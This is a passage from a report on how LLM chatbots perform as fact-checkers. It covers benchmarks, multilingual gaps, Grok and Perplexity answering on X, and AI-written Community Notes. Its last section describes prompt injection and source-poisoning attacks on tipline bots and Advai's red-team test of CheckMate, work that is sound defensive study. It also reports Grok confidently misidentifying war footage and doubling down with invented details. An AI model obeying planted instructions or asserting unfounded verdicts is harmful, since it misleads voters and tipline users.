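DeVerna and colleagues kept every test claim's own article in the database, but a real archive covers far fewer of the claims that people send. In the Checkpoint study of India's 2019 election, only 12 of the 119 text claims that people shared most in public groups matched a published fact-check. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate that fact-checkers around the world publish only about 110,000 fact-checks a year. An archive-based bot should say it found no fact-check for the other 107 Indian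 claims, but the PolitiFact test did not measure whether a model would. Fact-check C, the outdated "False" about the voter-list deadline, would also do less harm in this test, because the database included the correct article.

An open-web assistant would attempt all 119 claims. The PolitiFact test can't show how well it would do on the uncovered ones, because the assistant could find PolitiFact's fact-checks online. In an older experiment, reported in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could search Google for evidence on PolitiFact claims, but the researchers removed PolitiFact's own pages from the results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search improved the true-or-false verdicts, but results on the six-step scale stayed low and erratic, between 0% and 86%.

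### Claims that no fact-checker had reached

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a set of claims that is extended every quarter. The newest set contains 1,000 claims from January to March 2026, all from after the models' training data ends. Models may not use any source published after the claim first appeared. A model with web search is therefore in roughly the same position as an assistant that receives a rumour in its first hours, before any fact-check exists.

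Each claim has a reference score between −1 (false or misleading) and +1 (sound), and 0 stands for not enough information. The main measure is the mean squared error, the average of

(model's score − reference score)²

If the model gives +1 to a claim that should get −1, the squared error is 4. If it answers 0, for "not enough information", the error is at most 1, so a program that always gave that answer would average no worse than 1. An average of 0.18 is equivalent to one complete reversal in about 22 answers, with the rest perfect.

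The table gives the share of claims that each model correctly rated as true, false or undecided, followed by its error when it could search.

| Model | Right, from memory | Right, with search | Error, all claims | Text only | With images | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 91% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
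| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 77% | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 83% | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o, the best standard model in the PolitiFact test, came last among the five here, so its older scores are no longer a good guide to current assistants. Search made the biggest difference for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which often declined to give a verdict without it. With search, Gemini 3 Flash was right slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a larger error, because more of its mistakes were complete reversals. Claude's pattern would suit a tipline better, since a user who is told "not enough information" can still ask someone else.

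Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 a reasonable standard for acceptable fact-checking, and none of the models reached it. The developers have since released stronger models, and the next quarterly sets will show whether those meet the standard.

The same benchmark shows how much a model's training data can inflate its apparent accuracy. The models assessed claims from 2020 to early 2026 without search. On claims made after a model's training data ended, average error rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. The models had apparently learned many of the older claims and their verdicts in training. Any test on old fact-checks has this weakness, including the PolitiFact one, where every claim dates from October 2024 or earlier.

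Several models also tended to rate claims as false. With search, GPT-5.2's error was 0.54 on sound claims and 0.17 on false or misleading ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.64 and 0.13. Claude Opus 4.6 did not show this tendency (0.16 and 0.20). Only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks confirmed a claim as sound, so the team had LLMs write corrected versions of false claims for the sound half of the set. These may not look much like the true messages that people doubt, such as a real notice about a payment date, so the figures may not hold for such messages.

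Four LLMs, including GPT-5.2, also translated the fact-checkers' ratings into the reference scores. Human annotators independently scored 204 of the claims, and their scores fell on the same side as the reference scores 97.5% of the time.

Chatbots do well on recent events that news outlets have covered. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested commercial chatbots for 14 days on new factual questions about the news in six regions. Average accuracy was 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. A rumour about a polling booth in one district may have no news coverage, so 88% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of accuracy on tips. The researchers also warn that people rely more on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30% of the time, so they may be less prepared for its errors.

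### Photographs, video and voice notes

Videos made up a third of the tips in the Brazilian records from 2022, and images almost a quarter. In *VeriTaS*, claims with video were the hardest for almost every model. Gemini 3 Flash's error on them was twice its error on plain text. GPT-4o's error on claims with images was 1.14, higher than that of a program that never gives a definite verdict.

Images are no longer a weakness for every model, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better on claims with images than on text-only claims. The benchmark also covers real photographs with false captions, because the reference verdict depends partly on whether the picture matches the claim.

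The two Gemini models processed whole video clips, while the others got five evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the speech. Claude still had a lower error on video than either Gemini model, so access to the full clip was not decisive. The benchmark excludes videos longer than five minutes. It also has no audio-only category, so it provides no evidence about voice notes.

AI-generated media have become more common. They made up more than 25% of the claims in Rothermel and colleagues' data by the end of 2025, compared with 2% of the content that fact-checkers examined in India's 2024 election. The two samples differ in country and method, but a bot that only looks for old photographs with new captions would now miss a lot of AI-generated media.

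### Hindi, Portuguese and smaller languages

Qazi and colleagues tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that fact-checkers had rated plainly true or false. For most of the test they imitated ordinary users by adding "Is this true?" or a similar question in the claim's language. The models had no web search and ranged from Meta's Llama 2 (2023) to OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024), so the scores are out of date, but the differences between languages are still useful.

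Verdicts on Hindi and Portuguese claims were right less often than verdicts on English ones, by up to 4.3%. The models differed far more in how often they committed to a verdict at all. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict 27% of the time and the smallest Llama 2 model 82% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts were right in 81% of cases and the Llama model's in 63%. If both pairs of rates apply to the same claims, then out of 100 Portuguese rumours:

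- GPT-4 would get about 22 right and 5 wrong, and decline 73.
- The small Llama model would get about 52 right and 30 wrong, and decline 18.

Compared with a service using the larger model, a Brazilian service that could afford only the small one would answer many more people but send out six times as many wrong verdicts. Price was a constraint at the time. Qazi and colleagues estimated that checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with the smallest models, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview.

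For several models, accuracy depended more on the place a claim was about than on its language. Five of the models, including o1-preview, had 6.2% to 12.1% lower selective accuracy on claims about the Global South than on claims about richer countries. GPT-4o's 3.9% drop could be due to chance. Translation would not fix this, because the models may have seen less text about a state government in India than about the US Congress.

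The *VeriTaS* results suggest that the gap between English and other languages has narrowed for some current models but not for others. With search, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.17 in English and 0.19 in the other languages combined, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no worse outside English. GPT-5.2's error rose from 0.26 in English to 0.39 in the other languages, and that of the open model Qwen 3.5 rose from 0.24 to 0.35. Spanish and Hindi are the largest groups among the other languages, so these averages are weak evidence of performance in the small ones.

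*Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) found that open models from 2023 and 2024 verified claims better in English than in Telugu. The gap remained when the models could search for evidence, probably because the search tool found too few relevant Telugu documents. The models scored highest when the researchers gave them reliable documents, as in the PolitiFact test.

For languages with still less text online, the nearest evidence comes from a general exam. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compiled over 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 languages, including Marathi, Gujarati, Maithili and Santali. Gemini 2.5 answered 58% correctly and GPT-5 45%. The questions test knowledge and grammar rather than the ability to check rumours, but a model with scores this low is unlikely to judge a forwarded message in Santali reliably.

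Claim matching, which archive-based bots depend on, has a similar pattern. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested six open models on pairs of texts in the same language. Across four prompting methods, one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average macro F1 of 76.6 out of 100 for English, 74.9 for Hindi, 72.1 for Portuguese and 57.6 for Burmese. It scored 62.2 for Polish, well below Hindi, even though more text online is in Polish, so the amount of online text is not the only influence.

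Translating a claim into English before a model checks it often helps, but not always. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* tested this with two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model received 190 claims per language, with a fact-checker's article as evidence. Another LLM had removed the sentences that revealed the verdict from the articles.

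| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Translation more than doubled Llama's scores and raised Qwen's by four to eight points, but both models still scored lower than in English. Both did far worse when the evidence had been subtly altered. The test has no true claims, so a model that answered "refuted" every time would appear to perform very well. The paper describes a score based only on claims that fact-checkers had refuted, but Llama's German result equals 134 of 190 claims, and fact-checkers had refuted only 109 of the German claims. The figures may instead count how often each model answered "refuted".

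*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that translation helped claim matching most for languages with little text online, for scripts other than Latin, and for models with fewer than about ten billion parameters. Larger models did well on the original text in widely used languages. A Brazilian bot with a large model can therefore probably work entirely in Portuguese, while a service that covers Santali or runs a small model should try translation.

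*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026) tested 4,500 claims in nine languages and found that further training on the languages in which models performed worse reduced the differences in performance between languages more than better instructions did.

### Tidy claims and forwarded messages

Benchmark claims are much neater than the messages people send to tiplines. DeVerna and colleagues gave their models a single statement and the name of its speaker. Rothermel and colleagues had LLMs rewrite each claim so that it made sense by itself, and discarded any longer than 70 words. Qazi and colleagues kept only claims that fact-checkers had clearly rated true or false, and dropped those rated misleading or partly true. A forwarded message can be far longer, mix several claims and name no speaker.

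Nearly every benchmark item also has a verdict, because a fact-checker chose it and finished checking it. Two-thirds of the Ekta claims in India did not receive a verdict. A bot on a real tipline has to recognise pleas for help, prayers and claims that nobody can settle, and most of these tests do not score this ability.

PolitiFact checks claims about American politics in English, and LLMs have probably been trained on more text about American politics than about any other country's. DeVerna and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other fact-checkers. Given the lower scores on claims about the Global South, a model would probably do worse on the same kind of test with claims from state elections in India, at least when answering from memory.

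Tests on real messages give lower figures than the best benchmarks. In one study of 188 posts, Grok's live answers on X agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) tested five leading models on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the company's fact-checking platform. The models' verdicts were not unanimous on 63% of the claims. Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive, and the company benefits from showing that a single model is not enough.

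The 63% measures disagreement, not error, and fairly accurate models could produce it. If five models each chose the correct label out of five 82% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right on 0.82⁵ ≈ 37% of claims. An operator could have a person check the claims on which the models disagree. At the rate Lenz measured, fact-checkers would review about 630 of every 1,000 claims.

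## Grok and Perplexity as public fact-checkers on X

Since March 2025, people on X (formerly Twitter) have been able to tag Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok answers publicly in the thread. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an account that works the same way. Together the two accounts have produced the largest public record of people asking LLMs whether claims are true. Outside researchers can't count the questions people ask Meta AI about messages or grade its answers, because those exchanges stay between the user and Meta.

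In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The paper's February 2026 version includes 1,671,841 requests, and a September version has 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. Such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, with 447,083 posts, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

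### A public thread and a private chat

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 prompts and replies from Grok's first twelve weeks on X. An LLM sorted the prompts by purpose and classed 17.8% as attempts to verify something, more than double the 7.6% above. The two teams defined a request differently, and the smaller sample covers all languages.

Some people tag the bot on X to publicly mock whoever wrote the post. An LLM classed 24.4% of the queries Wack and Warren studied as rhetorical or as containing no question. Tipline messages are private, so a larger share of the doubts sent there are probably sincere. The audience on X is usually small, though. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes.

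Other users can also contradict a wrong answer on X or attach a Community Note to the post, whereas a wrong answer in a WhatsApp chat goes uncorrected unless the user happens to learn that it is wrong. Community Notes are short corrections that volunteers write, and X displays one only after raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. Grok can draw on displayed notes in its later replies.

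Requests on X are also shorter than tipline messages, typically three or four words attached to somebody else's post, while the texts people forwarded to Brazilian tiplines in 2022 averaged 637 characters. In Wack and Warren's data, users disputed a stated claim in 89.8% of answered queries and asked whether an image or video was authentic in only 5%, whereas images and videos made up more than half of the Brazilian tips.

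Of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected, 48.9% were in English, 6.8% in Portuguese and 6.3% in Hindi. The two studies that deal most directly with verdicts, by Renault's team and by Wack and Warren, both used English requests, so they don't show how Grok answers requests in Hindi, whether written in Devanagari or Latin letters.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate a sample of the posts that people had asked the chatbots about. In the February version of the paper, which used 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In the September version, which used 188 posts and three fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other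 59.3% of the time.

The newer figures are preferable, and they change the conclusion. In February the bots were significantly worse than a human colleague. By September the gap between Grok and the humans had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 188 posts. More than half of the narrowing occurred because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less in the larger sample.

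A score of 57.9% does not mean that Grok was wrong on the other 42.1% of posts, because when fact-checkers disagree no bot can match all of them. Suppose the score for each post is the share of the three fact-checkers whom the bot matches. If all three agree, the bot can score 1, but if they split two to one, it can score at most 2/3. Let u be the share of unanimous posts, and assume for simplicity that all the others split two to one. Two fact-checkers picked at random agree on every unanimous post and on a third of the split ones, so

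u + (1 − u) / 3 = 0.593

This gives u ≈ 0.39. A bot that always sided with the majority would score 0.39 + 0.61 × 2/3 ≈ 0.80, so the highest possible score is about 80%.

The published average also doesn't show which kinds of posts the bot gets wrong. Under the same assumptions, a bot that agreed with the majority on every split post could reach 57.9% while matching the fact-checkers on only 44% of the posts where all three agreed. Another bot could reach 57.9% while matching them on every unanimous post, which would make it far safer on a tipline.

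Of the posts that both Grok and Perplexity rated, the bots gave the same rating to 52.6%, while on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. Rand wrote on Bluesky that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots, including Musk's Grok, rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

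The February version also tested Grok models through xAI's developer interface rather than the bot on X. Grok-4 agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. So a model's results may not carry over to the product people use.

### Half of the doubted posts were true

Wack and Warren studied what people doubt, whereas Renault's team studied whether the bots' verdicts were right. Wack and Warren drew a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true", which gave 47,899 queries. Dropping deleted posts and replies left 29,294 posts. Grok rated 19,042 of these true or false, and 51.4% of its verdicts were "true".

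That share is based on Grok's verdicts. The researchers had a Perplexity model with web search check a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Treating Perplexity's verdicts as correct changes the share of true posts only slightly, to 50.2%. The two models may make some of the same errors, but they would have to have a great many in common for the real figure to be as low as the 8% that Wack and Warren found among the published verdicts of 39 fact-checking organisations.

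Unlike fact-checkers, who choose their claims, a bot has to take whatever users send it. Wisconsin Watch, which is in the same dataset and answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of its claims true.

As in the invented test of 1,000 claims, a larger share of true claims makes a bot's "false" verdicts less reliable. Take a better bot, one that catches 90% of false claims and correctly clears 80% of true ones. If t is the share of queried claims that are true, the chance that a "false" verdict is right is

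0.9(1 − t) / (0.9(1 − t) + 0.2t)

The table applies this calculation and the matching one for "true" verdicts to three values of t. The middle value is close to the share among the 2021 Indian claims that received a verdict.

| Share of claims that are true | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (published fact-checks) | 98% | 41% |
| 30% (Indian tiplines, 2021) | 91% | 77% |
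| 51% (posts queried on X) | 81% | 89% |

The bot is equally good in all three rows. Suppose its operator tests it on an archive of published fact-checks and finds that 98% of its "false" verdicts are right. If the operator then opens it to the public, and the claims people ask about resemble those on X, then out of every 100 claims it will label 44 false claims and 10 true claims as false. Nearly one in five of its "false" verdicts will be wrong, and one of those may be about a genuine voter-list notice that someone's cousin forwarded.

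Apart from Grok and Perplexity, X has no good way to reassure people that a post is true. Its rules allow it to display only Community Notes that call a post misleading, so it displayed none of the 2,981 notes in Wack and Warren's sample that volunteers wrote to confirm posts.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link that users could check. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

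### Wars and breaking news

Grok's worst documented mistakes come from the first days of wars. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, it misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base, according to AFP's *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025). It also misidentified a burning building in Nepal as probably showing Pakistan's military response. When a viral video seemed to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, Grok replied that there was no evidence of AI, but a forensics expert confirmed to BOOM that the video was a deepfake.

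These cases don't show how often the chatbots fail. BOOM's *Grok Your Facts?* reports that replies from Grok and Perplexity seemed fairly accurate, with many citing fact-checkers such as BOOM.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from a research group that investigates online manipulation, examined Grok's answers about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The video circulated during the June 2025 conflict and drew over 6.8 million views. The person who posted it challenged readers to check it with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes denied and confirmed the damage within the same minute, and some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

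If the answers were independent, there was about a 43% chance (2 × 0.31 × 0.69) that only one of two people who asked before the note appeared would get a confirmation. On WhatsApp, neither would see the other's answer, and both would probably believe they had checked.

Grok began citing the note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance and cited it in 67 answers, though some later replies still treated the video as real. But few questions come late enough for Grok to cite a note. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 968 ever displayed a note, and only 55 had one before the first question to Grok.

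Another fake in DFRLab's report was a video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported Iranian strikes, but their reports were not evidence that this video showed one. By contrast, when users asked about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, Grok consistently said, in more than 170 answers, that it could not verify the claim. That rumour was text, and no news coverage seemed to support it.

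Perplexity's bot and Grok both confirmed a false claim that China had flown military aid to Iran, according to NewsGuard. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard put it to 11 leading chatbots, and six repeated it as fact.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Genuine footage spread on X, along with posts that dismissed it as old. On 1 March, Grok told some users the video showed the aftermath of the 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, and told others it showed a 2021 bombing in Kabul. Later that day it gave the correct answer, as Chandra (2026) documented for BOOM in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar version, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast whose pictures looked nothing like the clip. Its next reply still listed supposedly matching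 details and denied that any strike on an Iranian school had taken place.

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites a Catalan report suggesting that other misinformation on X had shaped these answers. A bot that searches the platform where a rumour is spreading will find many copies of it. In this case the rumour was that real evidence was fake, so the answers seemed to confirm the doubts of people who had not believed a true report.

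ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) documents more errors from the same war. ASL19 is the organisation behind Factnameh, the only Persian-language signatory of the IFCN. Users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question, so asking in a different language can produce a different guess.

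Stanford HAI, an AI institute, tested six chatbots on news questions in February 2026 and found that their accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly off. This matters for tiplines because forwarded messages usually present their claims as true.

Grok was also at its most useful during the same war, when it passed on the work of Factnameh, a Persian fact-checker. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day and 214 times on 1 March. By 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school in Minab, and Grok repeatedly shared that finding with users in languages they could read, on the same day that it answered others with Peshawar or Kabul. ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the numbers measure how much Grok used its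 work, not how often Grok was right.

### Before and after the fact-check

Full Fact tested whether publishing a fact-check changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact-check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, with several entries covering more than one model. Of the 33 from before publication, 27 concern a picture or video and 23 involve Grok.

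Publication sometimes fixed the problem. All the models that had identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real gave the correct answer afterwards. But two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. Full Fact's articles were online by then, which made Google's retest much easier.

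Chatbots did well in a test of older falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that the American broadcaster NPR wrote with NewsGuard, based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically, according to Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026). The AI summaries above search results did worse. NewsGuard had already fact-checked each story, so the test did not cover claims in their first hours.

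Together, these tests suggest that the chatbots are weak mainly on pictures and videos of events that are still unfolding. Unfortunately, tiplines receive a great many of these.

### Community Notes written by an LLM

Grok's verdicts reach users without human review. X has also tried a system in which an LLM proposes corrections and people decide whether to show them. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run "AI writers" that submit Community Notes, which are rated under the same rules as notes from human volunteers. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026.

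The software took posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It rejected 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Notes for the rest went through checks on length, links and opinionated wording before submission. In three months the system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings.

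Ratings counted as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Politically neutral raters gave human notes about 0.79 and the LLM's notes about 0.10 more. The LLM's lead was nearly the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated an LLM note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the LLM and 13.2% favoured the human.

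Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.07% of the LLM's notes, against 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Their system had to wait until users flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the LLM's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed could be due to chance.

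These ratings measure whether people with different politics accept a note, and nobody compared the notes with a fact-checker's verdict. Raters tagged the LLM's notes as incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% against 22.6%), though the LLM did better on sources and neutral language. The trial is therefore good evidence that an LLM can write corrections that people across much of the political spectrum will accept, but weak evidence that they are more accurate than human ones.

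Raters tagged the LLM's notes "not needed" more often, 36.6% against 25.7%, frequently because it had mistaken a joke, satire or an opinion for a factual claim. An LLM on a tipline would also receive many jokes. The trial found little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is consistent with the record from the wars. Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search and tools that detect watermarks in AI-generated images.

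People still decide which notes appear on X. The Community Notes design paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), calls human contributors the system's "core and ultimate authority". But bots are writing a quickly growing share of the notes. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day, and Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at about 18% in early January 2026. Li and Bakker cite a May report that eight bots were writing half of all notes.

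### Fact-checkers' objections and researchers' replies

Many fact-checkers reject the bots outright. The Quint's *Can We Depend on Grok or Perplexity to 'Fact-Check' Posts on X?* concluded that they don't really work. AFP (2025) reported on Gaza photographs that chatbots had placed in the wrong country, and quoted an expert named Diesbach, who said chatbots "are not made to tell the truth" and must never be used to verify facts. Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher, told BOOM that LLMs have no built-in concept of truth and that their correct answers are often incidental.

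The agreement figures count against the general form of that argument, because a system that was right only incidentally would be unlikely to match professional fact-checkers almost as often as they match each other. Rand describes the models as reasonably accurate and likely to improve. Waghre's narrower point, that an LLM can't produce reliable facts where none exist yet, as often happens in a crisis, holds up much better. The tests of models on older claims don't contradict him, since most of those claims had coverage to search.

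Indicator strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single judgement about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but finds that its assessments may be right more often than wrong at scale. Indicator also treats a large number of "is this true" replies as a sign that a post deserves a journalist's attention. A tipline could use its incoming questions the same way, whether or not an LLM answers them.

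Angie Holan, the director of the IFCN, told AFP that assistants can give biased answers after people change their instructions, a problem that better accuracy would not fix. In May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification". An owner who edits a model's instructions affects its answers to every user at once, and in private chats nobody could compare replies and notice the change.

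The researchers' hopes also depend on people continuing to check facts. Grok's answers about the airport video improved after volunteers wrote a note, and some of its answers about Minab relied on Factnameh. But note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all declined relative to their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch, according to a study by Zhou and Hou that Indicator describes. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of questions to Grok about a post did not predict whether the post later got a helpful note. If Grok does reduce note-writing, it therefore probably does so across the whole platform, for instance because volunteers lose interest.

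Fact-checkers can limit assistants' access to their work by blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In a global survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these crawlers, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

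## Security tests and reported misuse

Grok gave wrong answers about the airport video and the school in Minab because it had too little evidence. Most people who asked wanted to know the truth, but tiplines also receive messages from people who want them to fail.

### What an abuser might want

An attacker may use prompt injection to try to make a fact-checking chatbot call a fake notice genuine, such as one telling voters to pay a fee to stay on the voter list. Prompt injection means placing text in a message or web page to make an LLM follow the attacker's instructions. A party that wants fewer people to vote might instead try to have the real notice about the new registration deadline labelled "False".

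Some abusers want the bot to write something hateful or dangerous so that they can publish a screenshot, which could hurt a small newsroom more than a wrong verdict would. Others may flood the service with messages until the volunteers give up or the LLM bill becomes too high. A flood also distorts the operator's picture of which rumours are spreading.

An attacker can also publish many web pages that repeat a falsehood, so that a bot that searches the web will find them. Or the attacker can open an account with a name similar to the bot's, which could give false verdicts and collect the phone numbers of people who message it.

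Someone could use a real verdict to do harm, for example by posting fact-check C, the outdated "False" about the voter-list deadline, in a hundred groups this week to stop people from registering. Someone could also crop "partly false" to "false", or edit a screenshot of a reply to attack a candidate. Readers can compare a doctored screenshot of an article with the article itself, but an LLM's reply goes to one user, so there may be no public page to compare it with unless the bot links to a dated fact-check.

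### Advai's test of CheckMate

CheckMate let Advai, a British firm that tests AI systems, attack it. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation that promotes AI testing, described the work in a case study in May 2025. CheckMate was most worried about wrong answers in ordinary use, changes to a message that people would not notice but that mislead the software, and inputs that take the service down or make it write harmful content. Advai tested the system from the outside, by sending inputs and judging the outputs. It tested text, images and captioned images separately because models process words and pictures differently.

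Advai began with 450 benchmark prompts: 300 prompt injections from the PINT collection, 100 prompts from BIPIA, in which the hostile instructions are placed in material the model reads, such as a web page, and 50 of its own. Next, its experts wrote 386 prompts to find ways CheckMate fails. LLMs then generated 380 more, modelled on human-written ones, and Advai ran these as 1,112 queries to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs.

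The evaluation was partly automated. One program extracted CheckMate's verdict, others checked for abusive language, and an LLM classified whether a reply contained disinformation. People still spent 115 hours on evaluation, compared with 6 hours connecting to the system and 16 building the tool that generated prompts.

An LLM can answer the same message differently each time, so repeated queries matter. If an attack works one time in ten, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.9³, or about 73%. Advai's 1,112 queries averaged just under three per prompt.

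CheckMate withstood a variety of attacks, and Advai credits its design more than the choice of LLM. The system reviews incoming messages and outgoing replies separately, so a message that misleads one step still has to get past another. It accepts only certain inputs and gives only certain kinds of answer, which makes it hard to use for writing something like a hateful essay. Each exchange has a single turn, so users can't gradually manipulate the model over a long conversation. People also evaluate messages.

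These reasons are plausible, but the case study reports no comparison with a different model or with the safeguards switched off, so it can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the LLM. It also gives no failure rates, although Advai ran the third stage to estimate them, so "resilient" could mean that one attack in a thousand succeeded, or one in twenty. Even a published rate would cover only the attacks Advai thought of, and a determined attacker will look for others.

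The benchmarks were a poor guide to how robust the whole system was, because instructions and review steps change how a model behaves. An operator who picks an LLM for its good safety scores still has to test the finished bot.

Advai also points out that a scam must both get past the bot and convince the person who forwarded it, and text that confuses a model may look strange to a human. As an invented example, if 20% of hostile messages get past the bot and 30% of those still look convincing, only 6% succeed. But the two steps are not independent. Once the bot has called a message legitimate, the user has a new reason to overlook odd wording, so the 30% will rise. The argument also fails for changes that people cannot see, which were on CheckMate's own list of worries. It doesn't apply to a flood or an embarrassing screenshot, because those attacks don't need to convince the user.

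### Falsehoods planted in the sources

A bot that searches the web can give wrong answers even if no one sends it a hostile message. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad documents can harm fact-checking. They took 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates that PolitiFact had rated clearly true or false, and collected 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects. GPT-4 judged each claim using one post at a time, and the researchers labelled a post "misleading" if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict.

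Eight models then judged the claims with and without these posts. Their instructions warned that the material might be wrong. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for four of the models.

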